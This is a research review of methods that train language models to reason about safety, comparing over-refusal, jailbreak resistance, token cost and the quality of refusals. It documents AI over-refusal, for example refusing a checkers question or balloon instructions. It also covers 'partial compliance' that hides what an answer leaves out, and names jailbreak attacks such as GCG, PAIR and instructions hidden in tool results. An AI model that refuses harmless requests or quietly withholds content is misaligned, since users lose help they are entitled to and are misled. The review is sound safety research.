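Adaptive Safe Context Learning (ASCL) keeps the rules in a separate document and lets the model decide when to consult it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 107 rules in 21 categories for *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*. The model first imitates about 3,500 examples, some with a lookup and some without. The loss excludes the retrieved text, so the model learns to use the rules without learning to reproduce them.

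Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards for safe answers and for helping with harmless requests. During this stage, the models developed a habit of looking up rules too often. A common action can reinforce itself simply because it supplies most of the examples, so ASCL gives the rarer action more weight. If *N* of the *G* attempts at a prompt made the same choice about whether to look up a rule, the weight of each is proportional to

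$$\left(\frac{G}{N}\right)^{0.5}$$

If six of eight attempts used a lookup, and the weights are scaled to average 1, each attempt with a lookup has a weight of 0.85 and each attempt without one has a weight of 1.46.

The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over five safety tests and five over-refusal tests.

| Method | Safe responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No safety instructions | 68.9% | 5.1% |
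| One-sentence reminder in the prompt | 84.2% | 12.7% |
| STAR-1 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| STAR-1 with extra harmless examples | 84.7% | 15.2% |
| ASCL, no training | 96.6% | 22.7% |
| ASCL, imitation only | 97.2% | 15.0% |
| ASCL, full training | 99.0% | 4.3% |

The results in the last row are probably too favourable, because the guard model that judged these tests also supplied the rewards during training. Nearly three quarters of the drop in over-refusal during reinforcement learning came from a single test, OR-Bench, and the harmless training prompts came from the same collection.

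One example from the paper shows how citing a policy can lead a model to refuse a harmless question. Asked "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", a model trained on STAR-1 with the extra harmless examples recalled its harassment and discrimination policy, reasoned that winning might demean the wife, and refused. ASCL looked up the rules, identified the question as one about a board game, and gave advice. Wang and colleagues argue that once a model trained on rules has matched a request to a category, the rest of its trace tends to justify that match.

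Wang and colleagues also tested whether retrieving a rule matters. They had Claude rewrite the training examples so that the model wrote phrases such as "According to my safety guidelines" instead of retrieving a rule. Models trained on this version had the lowest general reasoning scores of the four versions compared. The researchers conclude that separating the rules from the reasoning protects general ability, but they don't report that the rewritten version was less safe. Both versions appeal to rules, so the experiment compares reading a rule with claiming to remember one, and it includes no version without rules.

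Another experiment suggests that consulting the rules is often unnecessary after training. With a small penalty for consulting them on harmless but sensitive prompts, Qwen3-4B stopped doing so on these prompts within 50 training steps. Its over-refusal rate was 5.5%, compared with 6.0% for the standard version. Its safety score was almost the same (98.7% vs 98.9%), but its general reasoning score was lower (74.5% vs 79.1%).

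### A test that changes only the citation

STAR-1, CADA, STAR-S, PolicyAlign and ASCL all change something else along with the citations, or keep the citations throughout. A clean test would need two sets of traces that differ only in whether they cite a rule. For the earlier request about a flatmate's messages, an invented pair could look like this:

| Version | Trace |
|---|---|
| With a citation | "The privacy policy says I must not help anyone read private messages without consent. The user wants to read a flatmate's messages in secret, so I should refuse." |
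| Without a citation | "Reading someone's private messages without consent invades their privacy. The user wants to read a flatmate's messages in secret, so I should refuse." |

Simply deleting the first sentence wouldn't be enough, because the trace would lose its reason for refusing as well as the citation. The test would therefore go as follows:

1. Generate traces with the policy in view and filter them in the usual way.
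2. Rewrite every trace without the citation, keeping the reason, the decision, the answer and the approximate length.
3. Have the same model lightly reword the original traces too, so that both sets have been through a rewrite.
4. Train copies of one model on each set with the same settings, and repeat the training several times.
5. Compare attack success and over-refusal, with human labels for a sample of the responses.

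The harmless training examples need the same treatment, since a trace can also cite a rule that permits a request. The test would have to be larger than most in this field. By Miller's formula, it would need about 1,100 independent prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 20% to 25%.

The test should also include requests for which common sense doesn't settle the answer. Most people would see the harm in a request for bomb-making instructions without reading a policy. But a policy may also say how to word a refusal or when to give a limited answer instead, and a model can't work out a company's choices from general knowledge. Guan and colleagues value deliberative alignment partly because it lets them set these boundaries in finer detail. If citations help anywhere, they probably help here, and tests such as StrongREJECT would mostly miss the benefit.

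### Auditing and changing the rules

Citing a policy could be worthwhile even if it doesn't make a model safer. A reviewer who sees that a model refused under a particular privacy rule can check whether the rule applies and whether it is well written. A general statement about harm is harder to check against a company's policy.

Citing a policy only helps if the model names the right rule. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill by giving models a conversation and a policy with about 20 rules, then asking them to list every rule the conversation violated. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent of each other, 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when the policy used unfamiliar, fictional concepts.

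Listing every violated rule is harder than naming one good reason to refuse, and newer models may do better. But a model citing rules from memory can also misremember them. Even an accurate citation is useful for an audit only if the model used the rule to decide.

Being able to change the rules later is a weaker argument for training a model to cite them, because a model that has memorised a policy may keep citing the old version until the developer retrains it. Guan and colleagues expect OpenAI's policies to keep changing, but argue that training models to follow the current ones precisely helps OpenAI learn how to align models with any policy.

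ASCL's separate document should be easier to update, since a developer can edit it without retraining the model. But Wang and colleagues don't report changing a rule and checking whether the model's behaviour changed to match.

PolicyAlign requires only 50 to 100 steps of retraining and no hand-written examples. Wu and colleagues applied it to separate policies for medicine, law and finance. On one legal test, the average harmfulness of Qwen2.5-7B's responses fell from 3.9 to 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the model still answered 98.5% of harmless questions. These experiments added restrictions, and relaxing a rule a model has already learned could be harder. The paper leaves policy versions and conflicts between rules to future work.

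### Rules and the reasons behind them

Written rules also can't cover every case. *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of OpenAI's method, distinguishes knowing the details of a rule from following it as it was intended. Mowshowitz thinks the method works well for everyday safety, such as resisting jailbreaks, and for correcting the mistakes of a model that already shares its developer's aims, but worries that more capable models could technically follow every rule and still do something nobody intended.

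The experiments above test a much milder version of this problem. In the checkers example, the model correctly identified that its policy covered harassment but misjudged the policy's purpose. Example cases may help by showing where a rule stops applying, and the general rules in STAR-S may help because they mention the downsides of refusing. A trace can also state the purpose directly, for instance that people need to trust that their messages are private. This could make it clear why the same rule doesn't stop the model from helping someone back up their own messages. Such a trace would be closer to the uncited version of the flatmate example than to the cited one, so the proposed test would also give some early evidence on whether reasons can replace rules.

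## Does safety reasoning help chat models that were not trained to reason?

An ordinary chat model starts its answer straight away, so training it on safety reasoning has to teach it both how to judge a request and the habit of writing something before it answers. A reasoning model puts its reasoning in a separate trace, but a chat model usually writes it in the visible reply, as a check before the answer or as an explanation within it.

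Most chat models have also had refusal training. When Wang and colleagues tested STAR-1, Qwen's 7B chat model responded safely 80.7% of the time, compared with 45.4% for DeepSeek's 7B reasoning model before safety training. Further safety training therefore has less room to improve a chat model and could do it more harm.

Safety reasoning helps chat models resist jailbreaks, but much of the benefit seems to come from learning why particular requests are harmful, and less from thinking before answering.

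### A safety check before the answer

In *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to begin every reply with a check, using a method called Safety Chain-of-Thought (SCoT). The model summarises what the user wants, compares the request with categories such as self-harm, misinformation and privacy, and then refuses or answers. This reasoning follows a template and is written into the reply itself.

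The harmful training data started as about 5,000 plain requests. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI chat model, rewrote them in slang and dialect, and as role-plays and persuasive appeals. For harmless requests, the check lists "No" for every category, followed by the model's original answer.

Yang and colleagues also trained versions without the check and without the rewritten requests. The table shows the average attack success across 23 attacks that don't adapt to the model, including translations, misspellings and role-plays.

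| Chat model | Before training | Refusals without the check | Check, plain requests only | Full SCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 41.1% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

Training on plain refusals accounted for most of the improvement on Mistral, but adding the check stopped about nine tenths of the attacks that still succeeded on each model. Models that learned the check from plain requests also resisted these attacks better than models that learned to refuse disguised requests without it.

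The check helped most with disguises that were missing from the training data. After training on refusals alone, Llama answered 25% of harmful requests in Malayalam and 23% in Tamil. With the check, it answered 3% and 2%. The check made no clear difference for role-plays, which were in the training data; attack success was 2% or less with or without it.

Results for adaptive attacks are less certain because the reported rates are consistent with a test of only 24 requests. GCG's computer-generated strings succeeded on 88% of requests against Mistral without the check and 38% with it, a difference too large to be chance even in a test that small. PAIR's success rate fell from 8% to 0%, a difference of possibly two requests. The paper gives no over-refusal rates, so some of SCoT's safety could come from refusing harmless requests.

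Yang and colleagues also asked the original chat models, without further training, to check each request for safety. Three versions of this instruction lowered average attack success to 4–6% on Mistral and 3–7% on Llama, about as low as training on refusals did. The models could evidently already make this judgement when prompted. But the instruction also puts the user's request inside a larger prompt, which may weaken attacks that work by giving the model orders. Yang and colleagues didn't test these instructions against PAIR, where Jin and colleagues found that safety instructions made Llama chat models easier to jailbreak.

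### Traces written by cooperating agents

The quality of the reasoning may matter more for a chat model, which has no reasoning habits of its own to fall back on. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, used several copies of one chat model, Mixtral 8x22B, to write better traces than a single copy could. Their method, AIDSAFE, works as follows:

1. One copy lists the user's possible intentions, both open and hidden.
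2. Another drafts some reasoning and a response, with five safety policies in view.
3. Two copies take turns correcting and extending the draft until they agree or run out of rounds.
4. A final copy removes thoughts that are repetitive, deceptive or inconsistent with the policies.

Two chat models were trained on AIDSAFE traces for 5,000 harmful BeaverTails requests and 5,000 general ones, with a tenth held back for testing. The comparison models were trained on the two datasets' original responses, which contain no reasoning. The paper calls the first model "Mixtral", but it is an early 7B Mistral model. Each cell shows the result before training, after training on the original responses and after training on the AIDSAFE traces.

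| Measure | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, BeaverTails | 76.0 / 79.6 / 96.0% | 94.1 / 88.0 / 97.0% |
| Safe responses, WildChat (real conversations) | 31.0 / 33.5 / 86.0% | 95.5 / 59.4 / 96.5% |
| Safe responses, StrongREJECT jailbreaks | 51.1 / 67.0 / 94.0% | 72.8 / 59.5 / 95.4% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 1.2 / 12.4 / 8.2% | 0.8 / 2.0 / 6.4% |
| General knowledge, five MMLU subjects | 35.4 / 31.4 / 34.5% | 75.8 / 55.7 / 60.5% |

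Training on the AIDSAFE traces made both models far more resistant to jailbreaks, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. It barely improved the already careful Qwen model's responses to ordinary harmful requests.

The comparison exaggerates the value of reasoning, though, because the original responses were a poor baseline. Training on them lowered Qwen's rate of safe responses on WildChat by 36 points. A lack of reasoning can't explain that drop on its own, since Qwen had been safe without reasoning before the training. The AIDSAFE data also contained new answers by Mixtral, so the two datasets differed in who wrote the answers as well as in whether they included reasoning.

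A fairer comparison used traces that Mixtral wrote without discussion. Models trained on these traces were about as safe as those trained on traces from discussion, but they refused many more harmless questions. Kumarage and colleagues suggest that they learned only a superficial version of the policies.

### Reasons without apologies

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that 89% of responses in a common safety dataset open with a refusal phrase and then explain the refusal. They call the phrase the statement and the explanation the rationale, and tested what models learn from each.

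Like the SRG experiments, theirs started from base models, using four. This avoids interference from earlier refusal training, but the results may not carry over fully to finished chat models. Each model trained on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. Three versions of the training data paired the same harmful requests with different targets: an apology alone ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"), the reason for refusing alone, or the apology followed by the reason. No version included a reasoning trace.

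A model trained on reasons alone, without apologies, still declines harmful requests by explaining what is wrong with them. When asked how to blow up a house, the Llama model trained this way replied that this is illegal and dangerous. It also gave normal instructions for blowing up a balloon, which the version trained on both apologies and reasons refused to provide.

The table gives results for the apology alone, the reason alone and both together, in that order. Over-refusal covers XSTest and OKTest, another set of harmless questions that look dangerous. The last column averages four benchmarks that include jailbreaks.

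| Base model | Over-refusal | Compliance, plain harmful requests (MaliciousInstruct) | Compliance, jailbreak benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 / 35 / 60% | 2 / 6 / 2% | 25 / 20 / 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 45 / 24 / 48% | 1 / 6 / 0% | 27 / 15 / 16% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46 / 32 / 52% | 0 / 3 / 3% | 16 / 13 / 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58 / 29 / 53% | 0 / 3 / 2% | 15 / 15 / 16% |

Models trained on responses that contained an apology had high over-refusal rates, whether or not the responses also gave a reason. Including a reason in the training responses reduced compliance with jailbreaks on Llama and Mistral, with or without an apology.

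Training on reasons alone seems to have slightly increased compliance with plain harmful requests, but the result depends on the judge. When GPT-5.1 judged the same test, compliance after this training was at most 2% on every model. On AdvBench, it was at most 4% under either judge.

The over-refusal rates look high partly because Kim and Kim counted any disclaimer or ethical caution as a refusal. Their judge agreed well with human labels under the same rule. But by the same measure, Meta's own chat version of the Llama model over-refused only 17% of the time. Training on reasons alone is therefore better than training on apologies, but using 256 examples doesn't match a developer's full safety training.

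The gap grew with more training data. When the number of harmful requests rose from 256 to 2,048, over-refusal on Llama rose from 54% to 82% after training on apologies alone, but stayed at about 35% after training on reasons alone. On the other three models, over-refusal rose after both kinds of training. The number of ordinary instructions stayed the same, which may explain part of the increase.

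### Thinking first or learning reasons?

Kim and Kim also varied the wording and order of the responses. The next table averages over-refusal across the four models.

| Response to harmful requests in training | Over-refusal |
|---|---|
| Apology, then reason | 53% |
| Apology alone | 51% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 46% |
| One of 15 different apologies, then reason | 45% |
| Reason, then apology | 42% |
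| Reason in general terms ("this kind of behavior") | 34% |
| Reason alone | 30% |
| First sentence of the reason alone | 30% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 23% |

Moving the apology from the beginning to the end lowered over-refusal by 12 points, about half as much as removing it. Giving the reason first therefore helps, but it isn't quite the same as thinking first, because a reply that opens with "Counterfeiting money is illegal" has already rejected the request.

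Length made no difference. The one-sentence reasons averaged 98 characters, compared with 89 for the apologies, and worked as well as reasons almost four times as long. Content mattered more. A reason that names the act ties the refusal to that act, while an apology or a vague reason fits any request, as DirectRefusal's stock thought does.

A fixed opening can cause over-refusal even if it has nothing to do with refusing. "Thank you for asking!" raised the average by 16 points, probably because the models learned to follow it with a warning. The effect also shows up in how certain the models are about their first token. Kim and Kim measured this with entropy,

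$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where *p*(*v*) is the probability of each possible first token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is split evenly between two tokens. On XSTest's harmless questions, Llama's average was 0.25 after training on apologies and reasons, compared with 0.84 after training on reasons alone. A model that is nearly certain to say "I'm" has little chance to consider what "blow up" means in the question.

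Kim and Kim then tested whether these models would do better if they reasoned first, by putting "Let's think step by step" before every test question, without further training. Average over-refusal was 53% for models trained on the apology alone or on both parts, and 29% for those trained on reasons alone. The gap was as wide as before. The general prompt to reason therefore did not undo what the models learned from the apologies, though a model that has learned to open with an apology may simply ignore the prompt.

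The jailbreak results also suggest that learning reasons helps by itself. When the training refusals contain both an apology and a reason, the reason comes second, so the model can't use it to decide whether to apologise. Yet Mistral complied with 16% of requests on the jailbreak benchmarks after this training, compared with 27% after training on apologies alone. Learning to write the reason seems to have changed how the model processes the request. Reasoning-to-Defend models behaved similarly, keeping most of their protection when Zhu and colleagues cut their reasoning short. Another possible explanation for Mistral's result is that a longer refusal makes it harder for the model to apologise and then answer anyway.

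Thinking before answering probably makes chat models safer, beyond what they learn from the reasons in their training data. Yang and colleagues gave untrained chat models safety instructions that taught them no new reasons, and attack success still fell sharply. The benefit should be largest when the model has to work something out, such as the meaning of a request in a language it reads poorly. Separating the effect of thinking first from the effect of learning the reasons would require training one version of a chat model with the reasons before the refusals and another with the same reasons after the same refusals, then comparing them on unseen jailbreaks.

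### Teaching models to answer the safe version

The experiments so far add reasoning to refusals, while *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to harmless questions that look harmful. One AI agent wrote questions meant to seem as dangerous as possible, and another judged whether they really were dangerous. A question stayed in the dataset only if at least one of four chat models refused it and a further check found it harmless.

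Each training response has four parts:

1. It distinguishes the safe and unsafe readings of the question.
2. It answers the safe one in detail.
3. It explains the concern about the unsafe one.
4. It closes with a summary and a note of caution.

In the version for chat models, the user can see all of this. The version for reasoning models also includes a reasoning trace generated by DeepSeek-R1.

To make chat models, FalseReject trained base models on 12,000 general instructions, with or without 1,300 examples from its own dataset. Adding those examples raised the share of useful responses on FalseReject's own test from 57.4% to 98.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 65.5% to 99.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. On difficult questions from OR-Bench, the share rose from 44.6% to 64.7% for Llama and from 53.3% to 77.5% for Qwen. FalseReject didn't train a version on the same questions with direct answers, so the experiment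 can't show whether the models needed the reasoning or just more examples of helpful answers.

The scoring also favours careful partial answers, because it counts them as useful when the question is harmless and as safe when the request is harmful. A model that gave only such answers would score 100% on both usefulness and safety. Kim and Kim's judge would count many of them as over-refusals because they contain warnings.

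The training hardly changed resistance to jailbreaks. Attack success fell slightly in all eleven comparisons, but most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. For Qwen2.5 7B, GCG's success rate on 200 requests fell from 51.5% to 45.5%.

The reasoning version had a much larger effect on safety. After training on general reasoning data alone, Llama 3 8B responded safely to 17.1% of AdvBench requests. Adding 1,300 FalseReject examples raised this to 100%, even though the added questions were all meant to be harmless. The chat model could not improve because it was already at 100% after training on the general instructions.

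### Does general ability suffer?

Chat models can lose general ability when they learn safety reasoning, but the reasoning itself is often not the cause. The clearest loss is in the AIDSAFE experiment, where Qwen's MMLU score fell by 15 points after training with reasoning and by 20 points after training on the responses without it. Something else in the training must therefore have caused much of the loss.

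The loss of accuracy probably comes from the answers to harmless requests. AIDSAFE trained Qwen to answer general questions the way Mixtral does, while SCoT kept each model's own answers and reduced accuracy less. With SCoT, accuracy on grade-school maths fell by 3 points or less. Accuracy on the full MMLU test fell by about 2 to 3 points for Mistral and between 2 and 7 for Llama, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. Training on refusals without the check lowered accuracy about as much. When Yang and colleagues left out the harmless examples, both models scored zero on both tests.

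Kim and Kim found no consistent difference in general ability between models trained on apologies and models trained on reasons, though some of the individual scores behind their averages differed widely. On grade-school maths, Qwen scored 81.9% after training on apologies alone and 69.2% after training on reasons alone, while Gemma scored 58.2% and 65.0% respectively. With such small training sets, these differences may be due more to variation between training runs than to the type of response. In the FalseReject experiment, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B kept or slightly improved their scores on maths and MMLU when the chat examples were added.

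Wang and colleagues are more pessimistic about STAR-1's long traces, concluding that they suit ordinary chat models less well than reasoning models and that chat models trained on them lose more of their earlier skills. This is plausible because a chat model has to learn DeepSeek-R1's whole style of written reasoning to reproduce the traces. SCoT's short checklist, or a sentence explaining what is wrong with a request, requires a much smaller change.

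## What does safety reasoning do to length, delay and the quality of refusals?

A model that reasons about safety generates extra text every time, and users have to wait for it. If most requests are harmless, most of that delay falls on people who asked for nothing wrong. The length of the reasoning doesn't determine how good a refusal is, because a model can still give a curt apology after a long trace or a helpful reply after a six-word thought.

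### Training time and memory

Training on long traces takes little extra time. Huang and colleagues timed their two training runs of s1.1-32B on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Training on DirectRefusal's 1,000 fixed-thought refusals took 10 minutes, and training on 1,000 full traces from SafeChain took just under 15 minutes, 1.47 times as long.

Memory use rose only from 414 to 430 gigabytes. Most of the memory probably holds the model's parameters and the values that the training method tracks for each one, which take up the same space however long the examples are.

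A developer pays the extra cost of generating and filtering the traces only once, but the cost of writing a trace for users recurs with every request.

### How much of a trace is about safety?

Wei and colleagues measured the length of Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning traces on harmful prompts before any safety training. The last column below is an estimate from their figures. It assumes that traces were about equally long whether the model refused or complied.

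| Difficulty of the jailbreak | Average trace | Attack success | Safety reasoning in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 371 tokens | 9% | About 195 tokens |
| Middle | 712 tokens | 36% | About 240 tokens |
| Hardest | 1,096 tokens | 58% | About 155 tokens |

The model reasoned three times as long about the hardest jailbreaks as about the easiest, but it spent no more of that time on safety. It presumably spent the rest working out how to do the task, so a developer could cut much of a long trace without cutting any safety analysis.

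Safety training can also shorten responses to harmful requests. When Huang and colleagues asked s1.1-32B for the f-word in Spanish, the original model wrote about 900 words of reasoning before it answered. The version trained on SafeChain wrote about half as much reasoning but still listed swear words. The version trained on DirectRefusal wrote its stock six-word reasoning and refused.

### Delay and cost

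Suppose a model generates 50 tokens per second and hides its trace. The table shows how much longer a user waits for the first visible word if the model adds a trace of 10 tokens (roughly a stock thought), 60 tokens (two or three sentences) or 500 tokens (a full trace). It also shows the average number of extra tokens per request if 1% of requests are harmful.

| Added trace | Extra wait | Average cost, trace on harmful requests only | Average cost, trace on every request |
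|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.2 seconds | 0.1 tokens | 10 tokens |
| 60 tokens | 1.2 seconds | 0.6 tokens | 60 tokens |
| 500 tokens | 10 seconds | 5 tokens | 500 tokens |

If tokens cost $10 per million and 1% of requests are harmful, adding a 500-token reasoning trace to each of a million requests would cost $5,000, with $4,950 of it spent on harmless requests. Adding the trace only to harmful requests would cost $50. Even a 60-token check on every request would cost $600, twelve times as much.

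More generally, if a share *p* of requests is harmful, and the model writes a safety trace of *L* tokens on a fraction *h* of harmful requests and *b* of harmless ones, the average cost per request is

$$L\,\bigl[\,p\,h + (1-p)\,b\,\bigr]$$

With *p* at 1% and *h* at 100%, false alarms on 1% of harmless requests nearly double the total amount of safety reasoning. That total therefore depends much more on how often the model reasons about safety unnecessarily than on how long it reasons when it should.

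These figures apply to reasoning added to what the model would have written anyway. A reasoning model that already writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about a maths problem takes 20 seconds to do so at this speed, so a 60-token check adds little to the wait. The same check is more noticeable in a chat model that would otherwise answer at once. If the check is part of the visible reply, as in SCoT, the first word appears immediately but the user still has to wait for the answer.

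### Reasoning about safety only when needed

With RAPO, Wei and colleagues train the model to begin its trace with safety analysis even on harmless prompts. They accept the extra reasoning because a model that analyses only requests that look harmful might skip the analysis when a jailbreak looks innocent. Two methods from 2026 instead let the model decide when to check.

#### Safe Trigger

*Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the safety check after the ordinary trace. Its method, Safe Trigger, builds on the observation that models often identify a risk when they reread their own reasoning. The team showed DeepSeek's Llama-based 8B model prompts that it had previously answered harmfully, along with its traces. The model identified the risk in 45% to 88% of cases, depending on the test set.

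The training data comes from the model itself:

1. The model responds to a prompt in the usual way.
2. If the prompt is harmful, the model rereads it with its own trace, then writes a safety section and a new answer. The safety section covers the request, any risks that the trace missed and how to answer.
3. The model trains on the original trace, the safety section and the new answer.
4. For harmless prompts, it trains on the original trace and answer, with no safety section.

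A second stage trains the model to prefer some of its own responses to jailbreaks over others. Safe responses rank above unsafe ones, and among equally safe responses, those with a safety section rank higher.

After training, the models wrote the safety section for nearly all harmful and jailbreak prompts and almost never for ordinary ones. They sometimes wrote it for XSTest's harmless questions, but usually went on to answer. Across four models, the average jailbreak success rate fell from 27.2% to 7.8%, while the average over-refusal rate hardly changed, from 3.5% to 3.6%.

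Responses to ordinary requests stayed about the same length. Responses to plain harmful requests became longer after the first stage, but after the second they were only slightly longer than the original model's. Responses to jailbreaks ended up clearly shorter. Miao and colleagues observed that the original model often got caught up in the attacker's story, while the trained model addressed the main issue directly.

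For harmful prompts and jailbreaks, the average lengths include only safe responses, so that long harmful guides don't distort them. This is sensible, but each version's average then covers different prompts. The original 8B model responded safely to about half of WildJailbreak's prompts and the final version to 82%, so the final version's average includes many prompts that the original failed on. Comparing lengths only on prompts that both versions handled safely would be fairer.

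Jeung and colleagues found that a safety reminder at the end of the trace barely helped an untrained model. Safe Trigger's late check worked better, possibly because its models had been trained to change course at that point.

#### MOSAIC

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, applied the idea to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or file access. Their method, MOSAIC, has the model plan each step, optionally write a safety check, and then act or refuse. During reinforcement learning, a judge model compares attempts at the same task in pairs and prefers the safer and more appropriate one. The reward also includes a penalty for long turns,

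$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{L-400}{400}\right)$$

where *L* is the number of tokens in the turn.

The table gives average tokens per turn on AgentHarm, a test with matched harmful and harmless tasks. Each cell shows the figure before and after training.

| Model | Turns with a check, after training | Safety tokens, harmless | Safety tokens, harmful | All tokens, harmless | All tokens, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
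| Phi-4 | 30.5% | 37 → 11 | 57 → 81 | 230 → 175 | 226 → 180 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 9 → 36 | 17 → 37 | 124 → 182 | 122 → 188 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.1% | 15 → 0 | 88 → about 0 | 1,172 → 262 | 983 → 258 |

Only Phi-4, a Microsoft model, learned to reserve its safety checks for harmful tasks. If 1% of its tasks were harmful, it would average about 12 safety tokens per turn, down from about 37, even though it writes more on the harmful ones. Qwen2.5-7B ended up writing as much about safety on harmless tasks as on harmful ones. Qwen3-4B stopped using the separate check and kept any safety reasoning in its ordinary trace.

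Qwen3-4B's turns became about four times shorter, but the length penalty may be the main reason. It deducts 1.9 points for a turn of 1,172 tokens, while the judge's preferences are worth at most 3 points. Agarwal and colleagues didn't train a version without the penalty.

The training that produced Phi-4's savings also made it less safe. It refused 88% of harmful tasks, down from 94%, and malicious instructions hidden in tool results succeeded 39% of the time, up from 28%. But it also refused far fewer harmless tasks (19%, down from 43%). The model had been overcautious, and training made it more willing to act in general.

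The separate check seems to make models refuse more. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without the check, the model refused 59% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% in the main run and 75% to 94% in six repeat runs. It could still refuse, and it could reason about safety in its plan. But it also refused fewer harmless tasks, and fewer of the attacks hidden in tool results succeeded.

### What makes a good refusal?

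A good refusal gives a reason, doesn't lecture, and offers whatever help is safe. Researchers grade these qualities in different ways.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts responses into five strategies, from direct refusal to full compliance. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) scores the helpfulness of safe responses from 1 (no value to the user) to 4 (everything the user asked for). The table applies both schemes to invented replies to the request about a flatmate's messages. The scores are estimates based on OpenAI's definitions.

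| Reply | Strategy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Direct refusal | 1 |
| "I can't help with that, because reading someone's messages without consent invades their privacy." | Refusal with an explanation | 2 |
| "I can't help you read them. If something your flatmate did is worrying you, I can help you plan how to raise it." | Redirection | 3 |
| "Messaging apps usually protect conversations with passcodes and encryption, and many can run on several devices." | Partial compliance | 3 |

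Other scales treat explanations differently. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) grades only how much of the request a response fulfils, so a curt refusal, a refusal with a reason and a lecture all count as "none". *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point severity scale, where higher is worse. A plain refusal scores 3, one that cites a policy scores 4 and one that scolds the user can score 5. A refusal that explains the relevant policy could therefore rate better than a curt one on OpenAI's scale, the same on the first of these scales and worse on the second. A model can still consult a policy in its trace and give the user an ordinary reason instead of citing the policy.

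#### What users prefer

Zheng and colleagues asked 480 people to rate eight responses each. Every request came with an innocent or malicious motive for the participant to imagine. For example, the person asking for classic jokes might be compiling a book or looking for material to offend people.

Partial compliance reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with direct refusal. Participants' imagined motives made almost no difference, and whether the response matched their expectations mattered most. They liked full compliance best, even when the imagined motive was malicious, so user satisfaction can't be the only measure of a good response.

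Partial compliance also has a drawback, because someone with a legitimate need might rely on the answer without realising it is incomplete. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a deliberately vague response that appears cooperative and never mentions refusing. In the table, the user learns something about messaging apps but not that the model has held anything back. A reply can avoid this problem by stating what it leaves out and still giving the general information.

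*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues in which people found brief denials more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than informative ones. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites work by Pasch showing that users rate refusals on ethical grounds well below ordinary responses. People seem to want refusals that explain the reason without passing moral judgement.

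Standard training may discourage partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues found that nine leading models rarely used it, and that six reward models, which score responses during training, undervalued it.

### Training for safe completions

OpenAI changed its training to address this. Under the earlier method, a model learned to either comply or refuse, and its reward depended on whether it refused correctly. Yuan and colleagues found that this made o3, a reasoning model, sensitive to wording. The model gave full technical details when a question about setting off fireworks at a distance sounded neutral, but refused when the same question sounded slightly more suspicious.

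The new method, safe completion, keeps the first stage of deliberative alignment, but the model now learns to choose between three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without dangerous detail, or a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, each response receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

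$$r = h \cdot s$$

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear reason or a useful alternative. Some invented scores show the effect:

| Response to a harmful request | *s* | *h* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Curt refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a reason and an alternative | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Detailed answer that slightly breaks the policy | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

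The curt refusal now scores much lower than the helpful one. The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores, which is that an answer's usefulness can make up for a slight violation. How often this happens depends on how heavily the safety score penalizes borderline answers.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. On about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear. It was about as safe as the other version on the remaining prompts, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, its average helpfulness was more than a point higher on a four-point scale.

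Some of that increase comes from the scale, which gives a curt refusal the lowest score. The human ratings are more convincing. Reviewers compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained ones. They found the safe-completion response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained response more helpful 30% of the time. The share of clearly unsafe responses was a third lower for the safe-completion version.

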